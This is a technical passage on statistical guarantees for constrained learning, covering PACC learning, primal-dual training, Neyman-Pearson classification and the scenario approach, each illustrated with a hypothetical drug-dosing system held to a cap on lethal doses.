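PACC learning asks for near-optimality and near-feasibility together. Let R* be the lowest average ordinary loss of any system in the class that meets the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained system ĥ must satisfy both

R(ĥ) ≤ R* + ε and p(ĥ) ≤ α + ε.

The first theorem of *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* concerns the most obvious rule, which minimizes the average ordinary loss on the sample among the systems whose share of lethal doses in the sample is at most α. If the losses have finite bounds and the class has a finite VC dimension d, the theorem puts the number of cases needed at the order of

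(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

It also states that a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is learnable without constraints.

The proof rests on uniform convergence. Write R̂ and p̂ for the averages on the sample, and suppose that they are within ε of the true values for every system. The rule only considers systems with p̂ ≤ α, so

p(ĥ) ≤ p̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ α + ε.

For the ordinary loss, let h* be the best system that truly meets the limit. Then

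R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε,

and starting from ε/2 removes the factor of 2.

The middle step of the second chain has a gap. It assumes that the rule could have chosen h*, which requires h* to meet the limit on the sample as well as under the true distribution. The 2020 proof treats near-optimality as immediate and omits this condition. If p(h*) is exactly 0.0001, the share of lethal doses in a large sample will exceed 0.0001 about half the time, and the rule will then reject the best system.

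Chamon and colleagues construct a problem in which this happens on practically every sample. It has two candidates and two constraints, and the better candidate is exactly at both limits. Noise in the data pushes it over one limit when the noise averages above zero and over the other when it averages below. So, however much data there is, the rule picks the worse candidate with probability 1, for a loss of 1/8 instead of 1/16.

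Loosening the limit on the sample to α + ε closes the gap. Under uniform convergence, h* then always satisfies the limit on the sample, and the same two chains of inequalities give R(ĥ) ≤ R* + 2ε and p(ĥ) ≤ α + 2ε. The sample size in the theorem keeps the same order, though the rule is slightly different. Chamon and colleagues object that the loosened rule may return a system with an ordinary loss well below R*, because it can choose systems that slightly break the original limit. This violates their definition of PACC learning, which requires R(ĥ) to be within ε of R* on both sides. The 2020 definition requires only the upper bound.

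Constraints therefore make learning no harder, in the sense that the number of cases needed depends on d, δ and ε in the same way with and without them. Adding a constraint requires few extra cases, because each constraint takes a share of δ and the number of cases depends on δ only through a logarithm. However, a cap that applies only to children needs a full-size sample of children. The result also doesn't cover the difficulty of computation. With a neural network, even finding parameters that meet the limit on the sample may be difficult.

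### An additive margin against a small limit

The theorem allows p to exceed α by ε, which is harmless in many applications. Chamon and colleagues trained a classifier on COMPAS, a data set for predicting which defendants will reoffend. They required the predicted rate of reoffending in each racial group to be at most one percentage point above the overall predicted rate. On test data, the rate for African-Americans was 1.5 points above the average across groups. Without the constraint, it had been nearly 14 points above the overall rate, so exceeding the limit by half a point matters little. For the dosing system, an excess of half a percentage point would be 50 times the limit.

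With ε = 0.01, the dosing system could kill one patient in 99 and still satisfy the theorem's bound. The guarantee on p means little unless ε is well below α, and the required sample size grows as 1/ε². For d = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, an ε of 0.01 requires on the order of 10 million cases and an ε of 0.0001 requires 100 billion (both figures omit a constant factor). Vapnik's explicit formula, which has an additional logarithmic term, gives 2.9 trillion cases for ε = 0.0001, and even that many would guarantee only that p ≤ 0.0002.

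To get p ≤ α itself, the developer can tighten the limit during training. If the sample limit is α − ε, uniform convergence gives p(ĥ) ≤ α. With ε = 0.000025, for example, the sample limit is 0.000075. The tighter limit weakens the guarantee about everyday errors. A system is certain to meet the sample limit only if its true p is at most α − 2ε, here 0.00005, so the theorem compares ĥ with the best system that kills at most one patient in 20,000. If safer systems make larger everyday errors, the margin increases ordinary loss. The smaller ε also raises the sample size to the order of 1.6 trillion.

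The most extreme tightening allows no lethal doses in the training data at all, and it brings back the favourable arithmetic of the zero-failure bound. For a finite class of M systems, the probability that any system with p > α gets through n cases without a lethal dose is at most M(1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to δ gives

n = (ln M + ln(1/δ))/α.

For infinite classes, the standard result replaces ln M with a term of order d ln(1/α). The sample size now grows as 1/α, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/ε². The table compares the orders of magnitude, again with d = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and no constant factors.

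| Guarantee for the trained system | What training requires on the sample | Order of the number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.0101 | Share of lethal doses at most 0.0001 | 10 million |
| p ≤ 0.0002 | Share of lethal doses at most 0.0001 | 100 billion |
| p ≤ 0.0001 | Share of lethal doses at most 0.000075 | 1.6 trillion |
| p ≤ 0.0001 | No lethal doses | 92 million |

The last row needs about 17,000 times fewer cases than the one above it, but it rules out almost every system that meets the limit. A system with p = 0.00005 would give about 4,600 lethal doses in 92 million cases. To have a reasonable chance of giving none, a system needs a p of around one in 100 million. If the class contains no such system, training will not produce one, although many systems in the class may be well within the limit.

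A VC dimension of 1,000 is also modest. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters, which can be in the billions, and the values in all four rows grow in proportion to d.

### Training with a stand-in for the catastrophe indicator

The theorem assumes that someone can find the best system that meets the limit on the sample. In practice, developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The catastrophe indicator provides no such direction, because lowering a dose from 5 to 4.9 milligrams above the lethal level leaves the indicator at 1.

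The usual solution is a smooth substitute such as the sigmoid, σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−ag)), where g is how far the dose exceeds the lethal level and a sets the steepness. With a = 1 per milligram, a dose 5 milligrams above the lethal level scores 0.993, a dose at that level scores 0.5, and a dose 5 milligrams below it scores 0.007. The score falls as the dose falls, so gradient descent can use it.

The stand-in's average can be higher or lower than p. If every patient gets a dose 5 milligrams below the lethal level, nobody dies, but the stand-in averages 0.0067, which is 67 times the limit. If 1.8 patients in 10,000 get a dose exactly at the lethal level and everyone else is far below it, the stand-in averages 0.00009, which is within the limit, but p is 0.00018, which exceeds it. For COMPAS, Chamon and colleagues used a steepness of 8 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5, so a prediction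 of 0.4, which counts as negative, still scored 0.31.

Their algorithm therefore uses the stand-in for only half of the work. It begins with a multiplier λ of zero and repeats two steps:

1. Train the system to make R̂ + λ(average stand-in − α) as small as possible.
2. Count the actual lethal doses on the sample and replace λ by λ + η(p̂ − α), or by zero if that is negative.

Here η is a step size. While the system breaks the limit, λ rises and the next round of training puts more weight on avoiding lethal doses. Once the system is safely within the limit, λ falls. This is called *primal-dual training*, after the primal variables (the system's parameters) and the dual variables (the multipliers). Unlike a fixed penalty, a multiplier can change greatly during training. In an image-recognition experiment with a constraint on accuracy under attack, it climbed above 200 early in training and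 ended between 0 and 0.5.

Rare events make the second step slow and noisy. If p̂ is 0.0002, the multiplier rises by only 0.0001η per round, so reaching 750 with η = 1 takes 7.5 million rounds. The developer needs a much larger η. Rare events also hamper the first step, because gradient descent usually uses small batches. At p = 0.0003, only about one in 26 batches of 128 cases contains a lethal dose.

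### Which guarantee survives

The guarantee on the limit survives the stand-in, because the second step counts real lethal doses. Each round adds at least η(p̂ − α) to the multiplier. After T rounds that started from zero, the violations therefore add up to at most λ/η, where λ is the final multiplier, and

average of p̂ over the rounds ≤ α + λ/(ηT).

If the multiplier stays bounded, the last term vanishes as T grows. Uniform convergence then extends the result from the sample to future patients. Chamon and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that some system in the class meets the limit by a margin.

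The near-optimality guarantee needs a further assumption, that every training case lies at least a distance τ from the threshold for the systems that training produces. Replacing the indicator with the sigmoid then worsens the penalized objective by at most 2λ(1 − σ(τ)). With a multiplier of 100 and a steepness of 1 per milligram, this bound is about 0.009 if every dose is at least 10 milligrams from the lethal level. At 5 milligrams it is about 1.3, more than the whole range of the ordinary loss. A steeper sigmoid improves the bound but flattens the curve away from the threshold, which weakens the gradient that the sigmoid was meant to provide.

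A developer can guarantee p ≤ α by choosing a stand-in that never falls below the indicator and keeping its average under α. For example, the stand-in could be 1 for every lethal dose and fall in a straight line to 0 over the 5 milligrams below the lethal level. Like the condition on average shortfall that Atwood and colleagues used for their vegetable farm, this constraint is stricter than necessary, because it also penalizes doses that are close to lethal but not lethal.

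### The duality gap and random mixtures

The guarantee on the limit covers an average over all the rounds of training, and no single round has to satisfy it. A small example shows why. Suppose the class contains only a cautious system with R = 0.20 and p = 0, and a bold one with R = 0.05 and p = 0.0002. For a multiplier λ, the penalized objectives are

cautious: 0.20 − 0.0001λ
bold: 0.05 + 0.0001λ.

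They are equal at λ = 750. Below that value, training selects the bold system, which breaks the limit, so λ rises. Above it, training selects the cautious system, and λ falls. As a result, λ moves back and forth around 750, and the algorithm keeps switching between the two systems. Training may well stop on the bold system.

Some methods therefore return a random mixture, which keeps the systems from all the rounds and draws one at random for each patient. If half of the rounds produced each system, the mixture has p = 0.0001 and R = 0.125, so it meets the limit and makes smaller everyday errors than the cautious system. The developer has to draw again for every patient, because drawing once and deploying the result everywhere gives a 50% chance of deploying a system that kills twice as many patients as the limit allows.

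The example also has a *duality gap*. The best single system that meets the limit has an ordinary loss of 0.20. The dual problem, which chooses the multiplier that maximizes the minimum of the penalized objective, has the value 0.125. The gap of 0.075 arises because the dual value corresponds to the average of the two systems, and no single system in the class has that average.

A richer class might contain a system that treats half of all patients as the cautious system would and the other half as the bold one would, according to some detail in the record that is unrelated to risk. This system has R = 0.125 and p = 0.0001 without any randomness. A class is *decomposable* if it contains every system formed by combining its members in this way. Chamon and colleagues prove that a decomposable class has no duality gap, even if the losses are not convex, under two conditions. Some system must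 be strictly within the limit, and no single record can have positive probability, so that the population can be split in any proportion.

A neural network of a fixed size can only approximate arbitrary splices. The resulting guarantees are *near-PACC*, which means that a residual error remains however much data the developer collects. In the 2021 version, the value that the dual problem finds on the sample differs from R* by at most

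(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ),

where Δ bounds the size of the multipliers, M limits how fast the losses change with the system's output, and ν measures how well the class approximates blends of its members. More data reduces ζ but leaves (1 + Δ)Mν in place.

Small limits make this bound weak. The general bound on the multipliers is 1/ξ for losses between 0 and 1, where ξ is the margin by which some system stays below the limit. Because p cannot be negative, ξ is at most 0.0001 for the dosing system, so 1/ξ is at least 10,000. A sampling error of 0.0001 could then raise the ordinary loss by its entire range. At a multiplier of 750, the same error would raise it by 0.075.

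The near-PACC theorem also guarantees only that at least one of the systems that minimize the penalized objective at the final multiplier approximately meets the limit. In the example, both systems minimize it at λ = 750, and the theorem gives the algorithm no way to pick the cautious one. Chamon and colleagues report that this was not a major problem in their experiments. In those experiments, however, they updated the multiplier once per pass through the data without first training the system to convergence, a shortcut their theorems do not cover.

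### When the residual error vanishes

*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) removes the part of the residual that comes from fixing the class in advance. The class is a kernel space, a family of functions that can approximate practically any dosing rule, including splices. With n cases, the learner searches only the functions up to a certain complexity, and this limit rises with n slowly enough for uniform convergence to hold. As n grows, the error in the estimated optimal value goes to zero.

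Knowing the best achievable loss does not provide a system that achieves it within the limit. The remaining difficulty depends on a quantity that Rahimi and colleagues call the *closure-realization gap*. For the cautious and bold systems, the minimum of the two penalized objectives rises with slope 0.0001 up to λ = 750, where the bold system is better, and falls with slope −0.0001 beyond it. Each slope is the selected system's probability of catastrophe minus the limit. At the peak, any slope between the two is compatible with the curve, including 0, which would correspond to a system exactly at the limit. The nearest actual system is 0.0001 away from the limit, so the gap is 0.0001, as large as the limit itself.

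If the curve has a smooth peak, it has only one slope there, so every minimizing system has the same catastrophe probability and the gap is zero. This happens if a single dose minimizes the penalized objective for almost every patient record. Under that condition, Rahimi and colleagues prove exact PACC learning, meaning that with enough data the learner returns one deterministic system that comes as close as desired to both the lowest loss and the limit. If the gap is positive, the system can still exceed the limit by as much as the gap.

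They also give an example in which the gap is 1/4 and the violation reaches it. Two kinds of solution, one of them infeasible, achieve the same penalized objective, and the learner cannot tell which to return. The residual violation depends on both the problem and how slowly the ceiling on complexity rises. A faster rise might let the learner imitate splices and reduce the violation, but they leave open when this happens.

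These results have several limits for certifying a dosing system. They assume losses that change gradually with the system's output, so they cover a smooth stand-in for the catastrophe indicator, not the indicator itself. They also require a "recovery condition", under which the minimizers found on samples approach the true ones. Rahimi and colleagues give a general way to check this condition only when there are no ties.

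The required sample size also depends on the unknown distribution. Rahimi and colleagues prove that for a class this rich, no single sample size works for every distribution, even without constraints. They argue that earlier PACC results for dual methods have a similar dependence, because the margin ξ is a property of the distribution. For the optimal value alone, they give an explicit sufficient sample size under additional conditions. It contains the fourth power of (1 + 4M/ξ)/ε, where M is now the bound on the losses. With M = 1, ξ = 0.0001 and an accuracy of ε = 0.01, that term is about 2.6 × 10²⁶. For the system itself, they prove that a sufficient sample size exists but give no formula, so a developer could not use the theorem to decide when to stop collecting cases.

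### Constraints that hold almost everywhere

The constraints in *Everywhere Learning* are pointwise, so the dosing system would need p = 0. The natural rule enforces the constraint on every case in the sample. Uniform convergence shows that the trained system satisfies it on all but a small share of future cases. The 2020 paper had already tested such a rule on census data, requiring predictions of income to stay almost the same if a person's recorded gender changed. The trained classifier was insensitive to gender on over 99% of the test cases. A dosing system that was safe for 99% of patients could still kill a hundred times as many patients as the limit allows.

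It is harder to learn how much the requirement raises the ordinary loss. *Everywhere Learning* gives an example that can be restated in terms of doses. Suppose one standard dose θ has to be safe for everyone, and each patient tolerates a dose up to x, with tolerances ranging from 0 to 1. The ideal dose would be 1, and the loss is (θ − 1)². Since some patients tolerate almost nothing, the only dose that is safe for almost everyone is 0, which has a loss of 1. A learner that sees only a sample picks the smallest tolerance in it as the dose, and so underestimates the loss by up to twice that tolerance.

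If patients' tolerances are spread evenly, the smallest of 1,000 is below 0.003 with 95% confidence, so the error is small. If the share of patients with a tolerance below x is about e^(−1/x) for small x, very sensitive patients are extremely rare. The smallest tolerance observed may then be about 0.17 after 1,000 cases, 0.08 after a million and 0.04 after a trillion. Convergence is even slower for some other distributions, so no rate holds for all of them, even though uniform convergence holds for both the loss and the constraint.

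The learner is no more dangerous in the second case. With 1,000 cases, at most about 0.3% of patients cannot tolerate its dose under either distribution. But it fails to learn how much worse the everyday doses would have to be to protect those remaining patients. The 2020 definition of PACC learning would accept this because the learner's loss is below the optimum. *Everywhere Learning* requires the loss to be close to the optimum from both sides, so the same example counts as a failure there.

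With a constraint on every case, the multiplier becomes a function that assigns a weight to each kind of patient. *Everywhere Learning* shows that this weight is the sensitivity of the optimum to that patient's constraint, divided by the probability of seeing such a patient. The weight is very large for rare patients whose constraints strongly affect the optimum, and in the example it is infinite at x = 0. If no weight exceeds γ, the error in the dual value is at most 2ζ₀ + γζ, where ζ₀ and ζ are the uniform convergence errors for the loss and the constraint.

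The developer can impose such a ceiling by clipping the multipliers during training. This is equivalent to letting the system violate the constraint with a penalty of γ per unit of violation, so the improved guarantee applies to a relaxed problem in which some patients may go unprotected. In an experiment on predicting whether teams of AI agents would solve coding tasks, clipped training raised accuracy by 10.0% on the smaller of two data sources and lowered it by 0.7% on the larger, compared with minimizing the average loss. In the dosing system, a low ceiling would first reduce protection for the rare patients whose constraints carry the largest weights.

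## Two settings with sharper guarantees: capped error rates and sampled constraints

General theorems on constrained learning require millions of cases because training may select any system from a rich class. Much smaller samples are enough if the data only have to set one number, such as an alarm threshold, as in Neyman-Pearson classification. They are also enough if a handful of cases always determine the answer, as in the scenario approach from control engineering and optimization.

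### A threshold for dangerous cases

Suppose the dosing system has a screen that computes a safety score from each record. If the score is above a threshold, the patient gets the system's dose automatically. Otherwise a pharmacist decides. We call a case dangerous if the system's dose would kill the patient. The screen can clear a dangerous case, which is a miss, or hold back a safe one, which is a false alarm.

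*Neyman-Pearson classification* minimizes the false-alarm rate while keeping the miss rate at or below α. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the screen clears, however rare those cases are, so α limits that share rather than the overall catastrophe probability p.

If the threshold is set so that 5% of the dangerous cases in the sample get through, the true miss rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated data sets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate within the limit. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

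They propose an "umbrella algorithm" that works with any method that produces a score:

1. Split the dangerous cases at random into two halves.
2. Train the score on one half, together with the safe cases.
3. Compute the scores of the other half, which contains n cases, and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is the smallest number for which

Σ_{j=k}^{n} (n choose j)(1 − α)^j α^(n−j) ≤ δ.

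To see where the sum comes from, let t be the score that exactly 5% of all dangerous cases exceed. The miss rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below t, which requires at least k of the n held-out cases to score below t. Each case does so with probability 0.95, so the sum is the probability of at least k successes in n trials.

The most cautious choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest held-out score, so that the screen holds back every dangerous case in that half. The sum is then (1 − α)ⁿ, and the smallest sample that can work is

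n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05 this is 58.4, so the developer needs 59 dangerous cases. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 the minimum is 45, and with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it is 29. (Tong and colleagues print these last two figures the wrong way round.)

This is the exact zero-failure bound, even though the developer chose the threshold by looking at the same 59 cases. Choosing among 1,000 unrelated systems would have required a larger sample, but choosing among thresholds does not, because they are ordered. A single held-out dangerous case with a score above t rules out t and every lower threshold.

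With a larger sample, the screen may miss some cases, so the threshold can be lower. For α = δ = 0.05, it may miss one case out of 93, two out of 124 and 16 out of 500. The obvious method would have allowed 25 out of 500.

The guarantee on misses holds even if the score is unrelated to danger, but a threshold at the highest of 59 scores would then hold back about 98% of safe patients, an intolerable rate of false alarms. Tong and colleagues give no guarantee on false alarms without assumptions on the data. They also assume that the cases within each class are independent and come from the same distribution.

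### When dangerous cases are scarce

The minimum of 59 can be hard to reach when the protected class is rare. Tong and colleagues used data on the onset of state-led mass killings, with only 60 onsets in 6,365 observations. Holding out half of the onsets gives 30 cases, which at δ = 0.1 support a limit of only about 7.4%, even with no misses. Their plots suggest a limit of 20% on missed onsets if the false-alarm rate is to stay below 40%.

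Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung cancer data set with 181 patients, of whom 31 have mesothelioma. If mesothelioma is the protected class, the umbrella algorithm needs 59 held-out mesothelioma patients, almost twice as many as the data set contains. They instead assume that the measurements in both classes follow bell curves of the same shape, and calculate the threshold from the fitted curve. This removes the minimum sample size, but the guarantee then depends on the shape of the curve far from its centre. Relying on that shape may be reasonable for a miss rate of 5%, but a sample of 31 patients cannot test it for a miss rate of one in 10,000.

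The distribution-free version is still in use. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data in multidimensional arrays. The defaults are α = δ = 0.1, for which 22 held-out cases are enough.

### How close the false-alarm rate comes to the best possible

Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, study the other error, asking how far the learned screen's false-alarm rate exceeds that of the best screen in the class that respects the limit. In the simplest version, the learner knows the distribution of dangerous cases and has n safe cases. The answer depends on a property they call *three-points-separation*.

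A class of screens has this property if there are three patients, Anna, Ben and Carla, of whom one screen in the class clears only Ben and another clears only Carla. Thresholds on a single score lack the property, because the lower of any two thresholds clears everyone the higher one clears. A class that can clear either the patients above some level or those below it has the property. So does every class with a VC dimension d of at least 3, which includes practically any class of neural networks.

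The table gives the excess false-alarm rate for the worst distributions, without constant and logarithmic factors and for limits below one half.

| Class of screens | Excess false-alarm rate | Example with d = 1 and n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separates three points | √(d/n) | 0.01 |
| Does not, and no permitted screen clears everyone that the others clear | d/n | 0.0001 |
| Does not, and one permitted screen clears everyone that the others clear | 0 | 0 |

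If the class separates three points, the learner may have to decide whether Ben's kind of patient or Carla's is more common among safe cases. Frequencies in a sample of n are off by about 1/√n, so the learner can pick a screen that clears a smaller share of safe cases than the best one, by a margin of about that size. If one screen clears everyone another clears and possibly more, the learner only has to find out whether those extra patients exist. One in the sample is enough to show that they do, and a sample of n is likely to contain one unless they make up less than about 1/n of safe cases. If one permitted screen clears everyone that any other permitted screen clears, the learner can choose it without looking at any safe cases.

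For a fixed score, that screen is usually the one with the lowest permitted threshold. A lowest permitted threshold may not exist if many dangerous cases share the same score. Setting the threshold at that score clears them all and breaks the limit, but every threshold just above it is permitted, so there is always a lower permitted threshold.

In ordinary classification, the excess error for the worst distributions never shrinks faster than 1/√n if the class contains more than one rule. Capping one type of error therefore makes some classes easier to learn. This helps little with large models, because their classes all separate three points.

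The bound on the number of dangerous cases is much larger if the learner also has to learn their distribution. Kalan and Kpotufe let the miss rate exceed its limit by ε, and the number of dangerous cases that suffices is then of the same order as in the PACC theorem, about 10 million for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. The umbrella algorithm needs only 59 because it fixes the score first and uses the held-out cases only to choose a threshold. However, it compares the screen only with other thresholds on the same score. If the score is poor, a different score might have given far fewer false alarms.

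### Allowing the screen to abstain

Sometimes no threshold keeps both errors acceptably low. Suppose the scores of dangerous and safe cases follow two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. A threshold that misses 10% of the dangerous cases raises a false alarm for about 24% of the safe ones.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, use two thresholds and leave the cases between them undecided. Among the decided cases, they cap both the share of dangerous cases that are missed and the share of safe cases that are flagged as dangerous.

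The method tests every pair of thresholds on held-out data. For each class, it counts errors and correct decisions and uses these counts to measure the evidence that the true error rate is below its limit. A pair passes if the evidence is strong enough for both classes. The method then combines the passing pairs into the rule that decides the most cases.

Testing thousands of pairs would normally require a stricter standard for each one. Rava and Gang avoid this by linking all the pairs within a class to one random process and calculating the exact probability that it ever crosses the passing mark. The argument again uses the order of the thresholds. The selected rule meets both limits with probability at least 1 − δ.

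In simulations with 500 held-out cases per class, limits of 10% and δ = 0.05, the method left 42.2% of cases undecided when the curves were two standard deviations apart, compared with 19.4% for a rule based on the true distributions. At three standard deviations, the figures were 1.7% and zero. The selected rule broke a limit in at most 0.5% of runs, well below the permitted 5%, so some cases were left undecided because the method is conservative.

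At 42.2% undecided, the dosing system leaves more than two in five patients to the pharmacist, in addition to those the screen flags. If both classes have the same distribution of scores, the method may abstain on every case. In one such example, with limits of 50%, it does so with probability at least 1 − δ, however large the sample.

The guarantee still holds if the proportion of dangerous patients changes, provided that the patients within each class stay the same. The catastrophe probability, however, depends on that proportion.

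### From a miss rate to a catastrophe probability

Let q be the share of cases that are dangerous and m the miss rate. If the pharmacist prevents every lethal dose that the screen holds back, then

p = q × m.

If the screen stops all 59 held-out dangerous cases, then m ≤ 0.05 with 95% confidence. If dangerous cases are also known to make up at most 1 in 1,000 cases, then p ≤ 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, half the limit of 0.0001. Showing that p ≤ 0.00005 directly with the zero-failure bound would take about 59,900 ordinary cases without a lethal dose.

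The shortcut saves nothing if the developer has to find the dangerous cases by reviewing ordinary records. If 1 in 1,000 records contains a dangerous case, finding 59 takes about 59,000 records. The shortcut helps only if the developer has an easier way to find dangerous cases, such as running the dosing system on an archive of difficult patients.

An archive is a risky source because the bound on m assumes that the 59 are a random sample of the dangerous cases the system will meet, while an archive contains only the dangers that someone noticed. Suppose that 10% of dangerous cases are of a kind missing from the archive and the screen clears all of them. Then m can be as high as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and p can reach 0.000145, which exceeds the limit.

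The other factor, q, is the catastrophe probability of the dosing system without the screen, and bounding it takes a separate test. If the developer allows each of the two bounds a failure probability of 0.025, the number of cases needed rises from 59 to 72. Showing that q ≤ 0.001 takes about 18,400 random records if ten of them are dangerous.

Taking q from medical statistics instead gives a valid bound only if the system never gives a lethal dose to patients outside the group being counted. For example, perhaps 1 in 1,000 patients has severe kidney failure, and the developer tests the screen on 59 of them. If the system also kills one in 10,000 of the other patients, p can be as high as 0.00015.

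Finally, q is specific to one hospital and one version of the system. On a ward where 2% of cases are dangerous, the same miss rate allows p to reach 0.001, ten times the limit. Retraining the dosing system changes which cases are dangerous, so the old estimate of q and the old 59 cases no longer apply.

### Optimizing against every sampled case

The umbrella algorithm with k = n finds the lowest threshold that holds back every dangerous case in the sample. The *scenario approach* extends this to optimization problems with several variables by choosing the best solution that satisfies the constraint on every sampled case.

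Suppose the dose is a weighted sum of ten quantities in the record, such as weight, age and kidney function, so the system has ten adjustable coefficients. For each of N sampled patients, a reviewer states the highest dose that would not be lethal. Most everyday errors are doses that are too low, so the developer chooses the coefficients that give the highest average dose without exceeding the maximum for any sampled patient. This requires more of the reviewers than ordinary testing does, because they have to judge every dose a patient might receive instead of the one dose a finished system proposes.

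The problem is *convex*, which here means that a blend of two acceptable sets of coefficients is also acceptable. For convex problems with d variables, Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove that

Pr(p > α) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} (N choose i) α^i (1 − α)^(N−i).

Here d is the number of variables, not the VC dimension, and p is the probability that the chosen solution violates the constraint on a new case. The theorem holds for any distribution of patients, but the cases must be independent and the objective must not depend on the sample. So in the example, the developer needs to get the average weight, age and so on of the hospital's patients from another source.

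With d = 1, only the i = 0 term remains, so the bound becomes (1 − α)^N. Setting it equal to δ recovers the zero-failure bound. Choosing a single standard dose that every sampled patient tolerates, as in the example from *Everywhere Learning*, is a problem with d = 1.

For larger d, the sum is the probability of at most d − 1 failures in N tests of a system whose failure rate is α. An optimized solution with d variables therefore needs the same sample size as a system fixed in advance that fails d − 1 tests. At α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.025, a test with one failure and a convex problem with two variables both require 55,700 cases.

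With d = 10, α = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, the sum falls to δ at about N = 32,700. A single variable would need 13,800 cases, so nine further variables multiply the sample by about 2.4. Campi and Garatti list 29,513 cases for δ = 0.00001, so making an unlucky sample ten times rarer adds only about 3,200 cases. For the dosing system's limit of 0.0001, these case counts are all about ten times larger.

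### Why only a few cases matter

The proof uses *support constraints*, which are sampled cases whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. For example, Campi and Garatti look for the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. Three variables describe the strip, and three of the points are support constraints. Removing any one of the other 1,647 points doesn't change the strip.

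Suppose one more patient arrives after the developer has fixed the coefficients using N patients. If the dose is lethal for the new patient, adding that patient to the sample would change the solution, so the patient is a support constraint in the enlarged problem. At most d of the N + 1 patients are support constraints, and the new patient is as likely as any other to be one. The probability of a lethal dose, averaged over samples, is therefore at most d/(N + 1), which is about 0.0003 for d = 10 and N = 32,700. The developer needs a sample this large because p ≤ 0.001 must hold for nearly every sample, not only on average.

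Campi and Garatti show that the inequality is an equality for problems that always have exactly d support constraints, so no tighter bound holds for convex problems in general. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to learning from an expert's choices. If a specialist always picks the best dose according to a fixed weighting of d considerations, each observed dose imposes a convex constraint on the unknown weights. With probability 1 − δ, the chance that the learned weights rule out the specialist's dose for a new patient is at most 2(d + ln(1/δ))/N. This simpler formula requires about 47,600 cases in the example above.

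Their result also shows how such a guarantee can be empty. If the learned weights rate many doses as equally good, including the specialist's, the weights count as correct whichever dose the system gives. Such ties occur at the boundary of the permitted set, so Fatemi and colleagues choose weights away from it and extend the guarantee to the dose itself.

### Compression without convexity

If a few cases determine the solution, the developer could throw away the rest of the sample and get the same solution. Learning theorists call this *sample compression*. An algorithm has compression size d if every sample has a subset of at most d cases from which the algorithm would produce the same result as from the full sample. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986. It does not require convexity.

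The basic bound takes two steps. If a particular set of d cases determines the solution, the other N − d cases act as a test that the solution has passed, which a solution with p > α does with probability at most (1 − α)^(N−d). The developer does not know beforehand which cases will be decisive, so the bound adds up this probability over every possible set:

Pr(p > α) ≤ (N choose d)(1 − α)^(N−d).

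For the same example this requires about 115,000 cases, because the number of possible sets is enormous.

Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, closes most of the gap to the convex bound. Any set of d cases among the first m is equally likely to be the decisive one, which cancels much of the sum, and only the remaining N − m cases serve as the test. The bound becomes

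Pr(p > α) ≤ (N choose d)/(m choose d) × (1 − α)^(N−m),

with whichever m makes it smallest. In the example, the best m is about 10,000.

| Bound for d = 10, α = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001 | Main condition | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Campi and Garatti | Convex problem with ten variables | 32,700 |
| Berger | Stable algorithm with compression size 10 | 36,850 |
| Basic compression bound | Compression size 10 | 115,000 |

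*Stable* means that adding a case the solution already satisfies doesn't change the solution. The order of the cases must not matter either. Other researchers had obtained the figure in the first row for non-convex problems under a "nondegeneracy" assumption. Berger objects that nobody can check this assumption without knowing the distribution, and that it excludes distributions in which exactly the same case can recur. Hospital records with rounded weights and ages, for example, do recur.

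All three bounds require the solution to satisfy every sampled case, so a single unusually sensitive patient can limit the dose for everyone. Some versions let the developer discard r cases. Under the strongest assumptions that Berger reviews, discarding a case increases the required sample size as much as adding a variable would. Berger's own version for discarded cases makes weaker assumptions but needs a larger sample.

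### What fails for neural networks

Without convexity, the number of variables no longer limits the number of support constraints. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, give an example that can be restated in terms of doses. Each patient rules out one of the dose levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the algorithm picks the lowest level that nobody in the sample has ruled out. If seven patients rule out levels 0 to 6, it picks level 7. Removing any one of them would change the answer, so all seven are support constraints. The same holds for any number of patients who rule out successive levels from 0, so the number of support constraints has no upper limit even with one variable.

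A neural network has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its error is not a convex function of its parameters, and the usual training procedure is not stable, because adding a case that the network already handles well still shifts the parameters slightly in the next round of training. Even if the convex theorem applied, with each parameter counted as a variable, a network with a billion parameters would need about ten trillion cases for a limit of 0.0001.

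In *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025) find a similar obstacle when one party minimizes what another maximizes. When the sets of available strategies are not convex, their bound is looser and applies to a global solution, which gradient descent does not reliably find.

An algorithm may still have a guarantee when these methods fail to provide one. Berger and Jungers call an algorithm PAC if, for every limit and every δ, some sample size works for all distributions. A finite VC dimension is enough for this, and so is a finite compression size, provided that the algorithm satisfies every sampled constraint. They prove that neither is necessary:

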